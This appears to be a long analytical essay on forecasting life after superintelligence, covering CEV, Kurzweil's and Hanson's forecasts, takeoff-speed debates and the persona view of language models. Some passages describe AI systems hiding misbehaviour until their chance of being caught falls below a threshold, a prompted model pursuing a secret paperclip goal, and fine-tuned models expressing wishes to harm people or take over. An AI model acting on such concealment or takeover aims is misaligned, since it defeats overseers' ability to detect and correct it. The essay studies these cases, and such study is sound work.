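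An AI could plausibly correct a factual error, or a clumsy way of adding up people's wishes. It is much less likely to correct an error in the standard it uses to recognise errors. If it misunderstands what people mean by wanting to be better, it will judge every proposed correction by that misunderstanding and may reject the right one. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might converge on one result or settle into several, each best by its own criterion. He had no strong preference between these outcomes, provided that people ended up somewhere nice.

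The Last Judge could catch an obvious disaster. But a judge from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 because of interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future. The proposal also assumes that the judge could tell from a summary whether the world after superintelligence was acceptable, which would be impossible if that world were incomprehensible in Vinge's sense.

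### One starting point or many

Muehlhauser and Helm describe the proposal as programming an AI to want what people want before it improves itself beyond their control. This strategy fits best if one system rises quickly above all the others, because there is then one set of goals to get right and one deadline. The Singularity Institute worked with this scenario in mind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

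*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that grew out of an exchange of blog posts, is mainly about whether the scenario is likely. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its AI so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected improvements to spread between competitors through trade and imitation, as they do in the rest of the economy, so that no one project would gain such a lead.

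If Hanson is right, giving one AI carefully chosen goals would have much less effect on the outcome. Suppose a hundred companies and governments run systems of similar ability, and one of those systems follows CEV perfectly. It would still have to bargain with the other ninety-nine, and the result would depend on who owned the computers, which agreements held and whether cautious systems lost business to reckless ones. Even a hundred systems with good goals could end up in a race that none of their makers wanted.

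Initial choices would still matter in such a world, especially if many systems were copies of a few models and shared their faults. But developers would set goals again for each new system while earlier ones were already at work, so no single decision would settle the goals for good. Governments that wanted to influence those goals would need rules that applied while such systems were already in use.

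## Forecasts that described life after the singularity anyway

While Yudkowsky was charging members of his mailing list to speculate about life after the singularity, other writers were publishing whole books on it. Each writer's method of prediction depended on something in the present staying the same after superintelligence arrived.

### Moravec and the limits of matter

The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, five years before Vinge's NASA paper. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to match the retina's work of detecting edges and motion, and multiplied that by ten thousand to get ten trillion for the whole brain. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing, he concluded that a supercomputer would reach this level by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations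 per second in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them think.

Moravec asked what physics would allow in the period after that. He described people moving their minds from their brains into machines, and a bush-shaped robot whose arms branch repeatedly, ending in a trillion tiny fingers.

The safest assumption for a forecast is that the laws of physics will still hold, since no superintelligence can break them, although one might discover that people had misunderstood them. But these laws only limit what machines could do. To predict what the machines would do, Moravec also had to assume that they would go on competing as living things do, and that the machines would win. A single superintelligence without rivals would make the assumption about competition false.

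### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, placed the future at the end of a history of information with six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry, in which atoms form and combine into molecules.
2. Biology and DNA, in which molecules carry the design of living things.
3. Brains, in which animals store and process information themselves.
4. Technology, in which humans build devices that do so.
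5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up", in which intelligence spreads through space and turns ordinary matter into computers.

He connects the epochs with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of information technology to design the next, so the price of the technology falls exponentially. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

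His date for the singularity is 2045. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. At the low end of Kurzweil's range, each year's new computers will therefore add

(10¹² / 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

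which is his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, so the same spending will add 10³⁵, a billion times as much. Only then, he thinks, will the change be profound enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts found it unclear why the turning point should be a billion times human capacity rather than one. Kurzweil also argued that software would keep up because scientists' understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he did not show that it would be ready in time.

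The date depends heavily on the rate of growth. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, which would have to come roughly every five months to fit between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives the actual rate as one doubling about every sixteen months. At that rate, 30 doublings take 40 years, which would move his threshold to the 2070s, and spending ten times as much would bring it forward by only four or five years. He had expected the doublings to speed up, but he still wrote in 2024 that the world was on schedule.

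### Kurzweil's answer to the event horizon

In the book's *Epilogue*, Kurzweil discussed Vinge's comparison of the singularity to a black hole. He wrote that the singularity would bring vast but finite computing power, since the universe can apparently support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. He put the civilisation of 2099 at 10⁶⁰ and a single human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, and admitted that humans would find it hard to imagine what that civilisation could think or do. But physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and he thought people could reason about the singularity in the same way. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he wrote that seeing past the horizon was difficult but not impossible.

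Physicists can describe the inside of a black hole because they have equations, tested elsewhere, that they expect to hold there. Kurzweil extrapolates from a curve whose points all come from the work of human engineers. Yudkowsky expected progress to exceed the curve once machines did the designing at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. If so, Kurzweil's figure for 2099 would be too low, unless progress had already reached a physical limit.

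Even an accurate curve would show only how much computing there will be. Kurzweil (2010) accepted this limit in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, writing that the price of computing is remarkably predictable but that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win, or when peace will come to the Middle East. Yet he also described life after the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as expecting people to be funnier, sexier and better at music, and to live as long as they want. These may be reasonable hopes, but he could not have derived them from the trend in computing costs.

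Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps the six epochs, the law of accelerating returns and his two main dates, which are 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test by conversing in text as convincingly as a human, and 2045 for the singularity. He told Science Friday that the 2029 milestone would probably come sooner. But he had become more cautious about what follows 2045. In 2005 he claimed "meaningful insights" into the implications of the singularity, whereas in 2024 he wrote, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after" it. He now wanted to help people make the approach to it safe, and much of the book is about jobs, medicine and dangers in the decades before 2045. He also expected people to enhance their own minds fast enough to adapt, which is close to Lorrey's 1998 argument that the horizon recedes as people approach it.

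### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil put dates on many of his predictions, so others can check them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009 and 2019, among other years.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. Of the 147 he counted, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. "Essentially correct" included things that were still a few years away, because he had made his predictions by decade. He also interpreted his wording generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted this as true because people carried them in shirt pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which he counted only 108 predictions in the same book and rated 89 of them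 entirely correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine people graded statements for him directly, and a separate group did so through the volunteering site Youtopia. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers graded 105 statements, in random order, on the same scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

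| Who marked them | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil put the remaining 12 per cent of his predictions in the "partly correct" category, which the volunteers did not have. That difference in categories cannot explain the whole gap between his score and theirs. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. He thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance for such specific claims, though he admitted this was an impression, since nobody knew what score chance would produce.

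The percentages also depend on how an assessor divides the text into predictions. Someone who expects computers to keep getting faster can state this as one prediction or a dozen, and the dozen will mostly succeed or fail together. Several of the worst failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. One reader of Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived roughly as he had described, but carbon nanotube chips did not.

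Even a perfect score would say little about the world after AGI. Suppose one forecaster believes that present trends will continue through AGI, and another believes that they will hold until AGI and then break. They make identical predictions for every year before it, so

P(record | trends continue) / P(record | trends break) = 1

and the record, however good, gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to the other. A bad record is more informative, because it counts against the method in general. Kurzweil misjudged how soon people would want to meet in virtual reality, and he lived among those people and could talk to them. He would have neither advantage in forecasting what a superintelligence would want.

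### Broderick's impossible book

Broderick called the singularity "the Spike" and gave his book about it the same name. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) describes his project as "both quixotic and impossible" and warns that trends become less reliable the further anyone extends them. He still collected other people's scenarios and rated how much wishful thinking they contained on a "bogosity" scale from zero to ten. He gave biological evolution a zero, cold fusion about a nine, and the rising curve of science toward the singularity a provisional five.

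One of his scenarios came from Clemmensen, who had once defined the singularity as the point where prediction becomes meaningless. A student working at two in the morning connects a decision-making program to a database and has the combined system improve itself. By six it is running on the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day the student owns a controlling interest in a collection of large companies. Clemmensen expected something like this before May 2006.

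He also argued that nobody could logically predict the date ten years ahead, because most of the necessary progress would happen in the final year. Broderick found this persuasive, but the argument requires very fast growth. If knowledge doubles every T years, the final year contributes 1 − 2^(−1/T) of the total. That is half when T is one year, but only 29 per cent when T is two.

Broderick was more successful with a narrower trend. Using an aerospace engineer's method, he gave a nearly 80 per cent chance that someone would find a prime number with three million digits by November 2001. That month, a volunteer project found one with just over four million. The forecast covered a few months of a search that people had already organised and that involved no intelligence greater than a human's.

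Forecasting with a set of scenarios doesn't rely on trends continuing, but it works only if someone has thought of roughly the right future. Broderick describes a 1996 US Air Force study that consulted scientists, science-fiction writers and some two thousand people online about the world of 2025. It filled 3,300 pages and produced six scenarios, and he complained that none of them included a truly discontinuous technology. If a superintelligence acted on facts that people hadn't discovered, as in Yudkowsky's example of the air conditioner, every scenario could be wrong.

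### Hanson's emulated workers

Hanson made fewer guesses about technology and worked out their consequences in much more detail. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Hanson calls such a copy an em, for emulation, and applies ordinary economics and social science to a society of ems. AI scenario writers took up this method again in 2025 and 2026.

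If an em lawyer earns $30 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, copying the lawyer is profitable, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to nearly $1. Hanson concludes that most ems would work hard for little more than the cost of their hardware, and that most would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. Ordinary humans would have to live on their investments.

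The economics carries over because ems are people. Hanson had used a similar approach in an earlier essay on growth, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), where he let technology change while human preferences stayed the same. In his model, the return that investors demand is

r = p + a·g

where p is how strongly people discount the future, a is their aversion to risk and g is the growth of consumption per person. With p at 3 per cent a year, a at 1 and g at 2 per cent, investors demand 5 per cent. Hanson argued that evolution had set p. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so parents should value resources for a child one generation later about half as much as resources for themselves now, and a discount of 3 per cent a year halves the value in about 23 years.

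An em would start with the impatience of the person it was copied from. But the makers of a designed superintelligence could give it any p, including zero, and any degree of risk aversion. Hanson's equation might still hold, but nobody could fill in the numbers by studying humans.

He did not claim to see that far. He expected the em economy to double roughly every month and the era to last perhaps a year or two before something else replaced it. In two years the economy would grow almost seventeen-millionfold, and an em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience two thousand years. The book therefore forecasts in detail a period after machines reach human-level intelligence but before minds much stranger than ours appear. Its premise now looks unlikely, since AI companies have built increasingly general systems by training them on data, while nobody has emulated a human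 brain.

### What would be worth wanting

In a series of posts from 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky returned to the subject he had called fun theory in 2002. He asked what kind of life would still be worth living if people had solved their present problems and could live for a very long time. He didn't forecast whether anyone would get such a life.

He thought that many traditional utopias were places no reader would want to live, because they removed pain and work without putting anything interesting in their place. People enjoy learning, and a puzzle stops being fun once they have nothing left to learn from it, so a good future would need a continuing supply of new kinds of challenge. People also want their own efforts to matter. He criticised the Culture, the spacefaring civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, because far more capable machines, the Minds, make most of the important decisions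 and leave the humans with little influence over their own history.

These arguments depend on human values staying roughly constant, at least among the people whose lives are in question. A surprising future would not refute them, because a claim about what is worth wanting can be true even if nobody ever gets it. But superintelligence could let people change what they enjoy. Someone who could edit out boredom might be happy to solve the same puzzle forever, and Yudkowsky had to argue that this would be a loss. He relied on present human judgments, which was less of a problem for him than for a forecaster, because present humans were deciding what to build. If they agreed with him about the Culture, they would have a reason not to create Minds that pushed them aside, even if they had no idea what those Minds would do.

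## Whether gradual progress makes the world after AGI foreseeable

Moravec, Kurzweil and Hanson each assumed that some feature of the present would survive superintelligence. People who expect a continuous takeoff can assume less. If each AI system is only somewhat better than the last, nobody has to predict what lies past the singularity all at once, because each year gives some warning of the next. In 2003 Vinge similarly thought people could plan for a soft takeoff, but he had in mind a change that took decades, and a continuous takeoff could be much shorter.

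### Why a "slow" takeoff can be fast

Writers on AI often call a continuous takeoff "slow", which is misleading. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that smooth progress may well reach superintelligence sooner, because useful early systems would help build later ones. "Continuous" can also mislead, because progress can be smooth and still change pace unexpectedly. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses the word in its textbook for progress that is both smooth and predictable.

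*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that the researcher Tom Davidson avoids the word "slow" and instead estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. His model contains no sudden jumps, yet his median case takes only about three years. His aggressive case takes six months and his conservative one 16 years.

The best-known definition comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who proposed it in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output manages to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means annual growth of

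2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years of growth at six times the present rate, and after that things speed up. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30 per cent.

The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can replace human workers completely and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1 per cent of human output. Over those four years, AI alone nearly doubles total output and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI goes from about 1 per cent of the economy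 to 75 per cent in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, but anyone living through it would hardly notice the difference.

The test also gives odd results when applied to history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for periods in which world output doubled without having earlier doubled over a period four times as long. There seem to be only two, although the records are sparse. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and again between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. By this test, the spread of farming looks like a fast takeoff, though it took thousands of years, and the Industrial Revolution counts as a slow one. This is because the test compares growth with earlier growth and doesn't measure whether people had time to understand what was happening.

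### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about such jumps on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Their disagreement about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world depended on how far anyone could use past growth to predict growth after AI arrived.

Hanson thought history was a good guide. Economic growth had sped up a hundredfold or more on three occasions, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he extended that pattern to forecast an economy that doubled every month. The first humans had displaced their rivals, but about half of farming's spread came from neighbours who copied the farmers or interbred with them, and Edinburgh gained only a modest advantage from industrialising early.

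He also used the engineer Douglas Engelbart's work as a test case for tools that improve tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had foreseen a great deal and had the kind of feedback loop that was supposed to produce an explosion, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

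Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the engineers' brains. In his view, writing and science had changed human thinking only superficially, so throughout history roughly constant minds had produced better and better products. With an AI that rewrote itself, the mind would change too, and a graph of products against time would stop being useful. He argued that forecasters should instead plot output against the thinking that produces it.

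Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be predicting about sixty doublings of capability in a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that he expected some years of work before an AI reached the critical point and that his argument would hold just as well if the surge lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI were visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before.

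Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson compared minds to cities. Few people would move to a better-planned New York built elsewhere, because most of what makes a city valuable has accumulated in it bit by bit. If minds are like this, AI should improve gradually as it acquires knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights about design mattered more. He argued that a mostly correct design may not produce a mostly capable mind, just as dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly doesn't reach him.

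Later language models fit Hanson's view better, since much of their ability comes from training on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that such training had produced a shallow kind of generality, but he still expected someone to find the deeper kind.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, making as many new chips as already exist takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. These delays make the takeoff of minutes, hours or days that Bostrom described in 2014 look very unlikely.

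The available estimates do not settle whether progress would accelerate. Software progress speeds up only if doubling research effort more than doubles output. The central estimate is that each doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is compatible with progress slowing down or accelerating very quickly. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and 90 per cent once robots build the factories as well. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

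Takeoff could be gradual, rapid, or something in between that is bumpy. In a gradual takeoff, software and chip design are not enough to speed up progress sharply, so it begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only as robots expand industry. In a rapid takeoff, software becomes at least a million times more efficient within months and shortens the delays in everything else. In a bumpy takeoff, software improves by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and the industrial feedback loops begin slowly some time later. Even without a sudden jump, a forecaster who extended the software surge in a bumpy takeoff would expect far too much in the next few years, while one who extended the lull would be unprepared for what followed.

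### From a smooth curve to a plan

The argument that gradual progress lets people plan for the world after AGI has three parts. Researchers can study weaker systems to learn how stronger ones will behave. Courts, governments and markets will still be working during the transition, so someone will be there to carry out a plan. And people can forecast each step from the one before, even if they could not have forecast the last step from the first.

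*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a version of this view and says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, probably holds it. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand, so people should be willing to start earlier in exchange for a slower takeoff. This trade-off makes sense only if people learn from the systems they encounter along the way.

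### What weaker systems can teach

Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI will come before any incredibly intelligent one, and that it would change the world almost as much. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary on this argument followed by a conversation, Yudkowsky agrees in some sense that the slightly worse AI will come first, but he rejects the claim about its effect and offers counterexamples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago, an almost critical reactor was of little use to anyone. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did so well enough to begin replacing other methods. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the equipment in a human brain, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

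Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building things, so their uselessness at it is little evidence of what happens when engineers try to make every version of a system useful. This seems right. Companies have sold successive generations of language models, each more useful than the last, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some small change in design could bring many abilities at once, and the human brain shows that at least one such change exists.

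His example of concealment is more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn from intermediate systems. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would behave well, because it would expect to be caught. Suppose it gains G if it succeeds, loses L if it is caught, and has a probability p of being caught. Misbehaving pays only when

p < G / (G + L)

If being caught is 19 times as bad for the machine as success is good, the threshold for p, its chance of being caught, is 5 per cent. An improvement that lowered p from 6 to 4 per cent would look tiny on any graph of ability, but it would reverse the machine's behaviour, even if the operators had years of records showing that it behaved well.

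Weaker systems are therefore better evidence of what stronger ones will be able to do than of what they will choose to do. An AI with no hidden aims would not behave like the one in Yudkowsky's example, but its makers cannot establish that it has none just by watching it while it expects any misbehavior to be caught.

### Fifty years in five

Suppose institutions survive but change runs ten times faster than before, as it would if AI brought a century's progress in a decade. A five-year plan would then have to cover as much change as a fifty-year plan used to. A government writing a fifty-year plan in 1970 would have had to allow for the personal computer, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the web and the smartphone. Forethought thinks AI progress could conceivably become a hundred times as fast as in recent years, in which case a government's four-year term would see as much AI progress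 as four hundred years at the old rate.

Society would probably not change that fast. More's surge depended on machines having to wait for people, and Yudkowsky makes a similar point about vaccines. Researchers can already design one in a day, and most of the remaining time goes on procedure, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Slow institutions keep the world familiar for longer, but they also respond slowly to danger. Yudkowsky complained that during the Covid pandemic governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better with AI.

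Which institutions would still matter depends partly on which feedback loop drives progress. If software improvements alone are enough, Forethought expects power to concentrate among the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most of them in the United States, and perhaps in a single company. If progress needs mines, power stations and factories, many more countries will have a share in it, including China and the Gulf states. A planner in Brazil or Poland would want to know which to expect before deciding what to negotiate for, but a smooth rise in AI capability is compatible with both.

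### Forecasting each step from the last

Recent measurements show steady progress, though its rate has changed at times. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch's later figures, which run to September 2026, give a similar rate. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from April 2024 would have expected a gain of about 16 points in two years, but the actual gain was nearer 30, even though there was no great leap.

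METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected some recent values downwards by up to a fifth, and Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gives roughly four months. All three are reasonable readings of a smooth trend. Extended for three years, they give very different results:

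| Doubling time | Growth in task length after three years |
|---|---|
| 196 days | about 50 times |
| 4 months | about 500 times |
| 89 days | about 5,000 times |

Small errors in the estimated rate of progress become very large errors in the forecast because they compound at each step. People can limit these errors by forecasting only one year ahead and correcting the forecast every year. This is the most useful thing gradual progress offers, because it lets people act on what they have just seen, provided they can still change course by then.

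They also need reliable measurements. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours". METR's graph could therefore miss a jump beyond that length. It is also hard to infer much about society from either measure. World output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, so these curves do not yet cover the effects that Christiano's test is meant to detect.

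Extrapolating from smooth trends has misled people before. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that people who disagree about the future of AI mostly disagree about how technology has changed through history, and that technical expertise does not settle this. Forecasts also depend heavily on the period used for extrapolation. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that someone who extrapolated from the progress of the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth.

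### Losing control without a jump

Gradual progress would allow some predictions that would make little sense after a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), for example, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually fills these roles better and more cheaply, each institution would have less reason to serve human interests, even without a machine rebellion.

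Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that does not. A state that raises most of its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs. The changes also reinforce one another, because once governments and companies no longer depend on voters and workers, the companies can lobby the governments with less opposition. People may find each step convenient, and by the time they object, they may no longer be able to apply pressure by striking or withholding taxes.

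One objection is that people would have AI advisers too. If those advisers were trustworthy, they could explain where events were leading, and people could use the law to keep their share of power while they still had it. This makes the outcome look less inevitable than the mechanism suggests. The objection is strongest for people who own something or can vote as a group, and weaker for redundant workers, since advice can't restore their bargaining power.

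*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* reaches a bleaker conclusion even though its assumptions are more optimistic. It supposes that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, that experiments on near-human AI are reasonably informative, and that defences stop any single system from running away. It also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment or sets up a lasting safeguard. Its moderately confident guess is that most biological humans would still die, or have to give up their humanity, within 10 to 80 years.

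The reasoning comes largely from Hanson. Digital minds can copy themselves, and a few lineages will want to take as much as they can. While unused matter and energy remain in the solar system, generous machines can leave the Earth alone without falling behind. Once these run out, the lineages that take more will have more descendants. Like Moravec's forecast, this depends on continued competition, which one dominant coalition could prevent.

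The post accepts that well-meaning superintelligences might see the danger and agree to stop it. But they would have to act while those who cared were still the most powerful, and a year's delay might give fast minds hundreds or thousands of years of their own time to change. Hanson objects that permanently preventing such competition would take extreme control over every mind in reach, which might also prevent much that was worth having.

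One commenter on the post preferred to muddle through, because planning for a future that nobody can yet foresee might make matters worse. The commenter imagined someone in 1712 looking at the first industrial steam engines and wanting the consequences to go well. That person might have foreseen engines in mills, ships and trains, but not everything that would follow from them. The Industrial Revolution, which those engines began, was a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

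## Whether training on human data makes superintelligence less alien

A gradual takeoff would give people time to get to know AI systems, which would be easier if the systems resembled people. Early writers on superintelligence mostly expected that they wouldn't. They pictured a mind that programmers would design from scratch, with nothing human in it except what the programmers managed to put there, which is why Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that programmers would leave most human values out.

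Developers first train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. A superintelligence that grew out of such a model might be less alien than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. If so, those planning for the world after it could start from what they know about people.

A superintelligence could be "less alien" in three ways. It might share human concepts, and so know what people mean by honesty or harm. It might share human motives, and so care about honesty and harm much as people do. Or it might behave in ways that people could predict. Any of these can be true without the others. A swindler understands honesty well, because he needs to know what honest people expect, but he doesn't share their motives. Sisters who want the same things still surprise each other, and anyone can predict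 a thermostat, which has neither concepts nor motives.

### Concepts that different models share

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI models are converging on one way of representing the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows because both come from the same world, so a model that becomes good enough at predicting either should learn something about the things they depict.

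Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so general models can differ less in the representations they use. A larger model is also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

To test the idea, they compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A model turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers, and two items count as similar if their lists are close. For each picture i, let Aᵢ be the k pictures that the vision model places nearest to it, and Bᵢ the pictures whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average over all pictures of

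|Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

With k set at 10, a score of 1 would mean that the two models' ten neighbours always matched, and random choice would give about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Vision models and language models seem to agree only roughly on which things are alike. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the test used only 1,024 pictures, so two models might choose the same neighbour because nothing closer was available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It held steady only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Both kinds of model can tell cars from horses, but they sort the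 cars differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions naming the same make.

Koepke and colleagues also reported that, among newer language models, better models no longer agreed more with vision models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced this partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, agreement rose with a language model's score on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). The best language-vision pairs had agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But agreement did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics, although Huh and colleagues had earlier seen a relationship.

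All of this compares machines with machines. Huh and colleagues came closest to a comparison with people when they reproduced a smaller result, that language models trained only on text arranged colours much as human vision does.

If the hypothesis is right, the concepts would be similar even without human data. A machine that learned from telescopes and seismographs would end up with much the same ideas about stars and earthquakes as one that learned from textbooks. Human writing matters more for ideas that no picture can convey, and Huh and colleagues give the example of belief in the freedom of speech. Consent, ownership and fairness are also such ideas, and anyone planning a society would want a superintelligence to understand them.

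### Characters and their motives

A machine can understand fairness without being fair. The argument that human text might supply motives as well as understanding begins with Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus that appeared shortly before ChatGPT. Earlier writers had sorted imaginary AIs into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus thought language models such as GPT were none of these. If training produces a system that only predicts, the system is a simulator, and the people and machines in its text are simulations.

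Janus compared a simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person running for a bus, but only the person wants anything. A language model can likewise continue a story about a nurse or a poisoner, and it makes sense to ask what the nurse wants even if the model has no goals.

Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed this idea into an account of present-day assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to play a vast range of characters while learning to predict text. Developers then train it further on conversations with users, which mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, people who want to predict what Claude will do should ask what sort of character it is.

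In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, a Claude model that was asked why humans crave sugar wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In a third, researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are common in stories about dangerous AI. The characters a model learns from human writing therefore include people's ideas of inhuman machines, and developers can try to change which characters it learns. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training text made the resulting assistant behave better.

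More serious evidence comes from a discovery called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained several models to answer ordinary programming requests with code containing security holes. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. On a set of selected questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time after this training and never before it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material.

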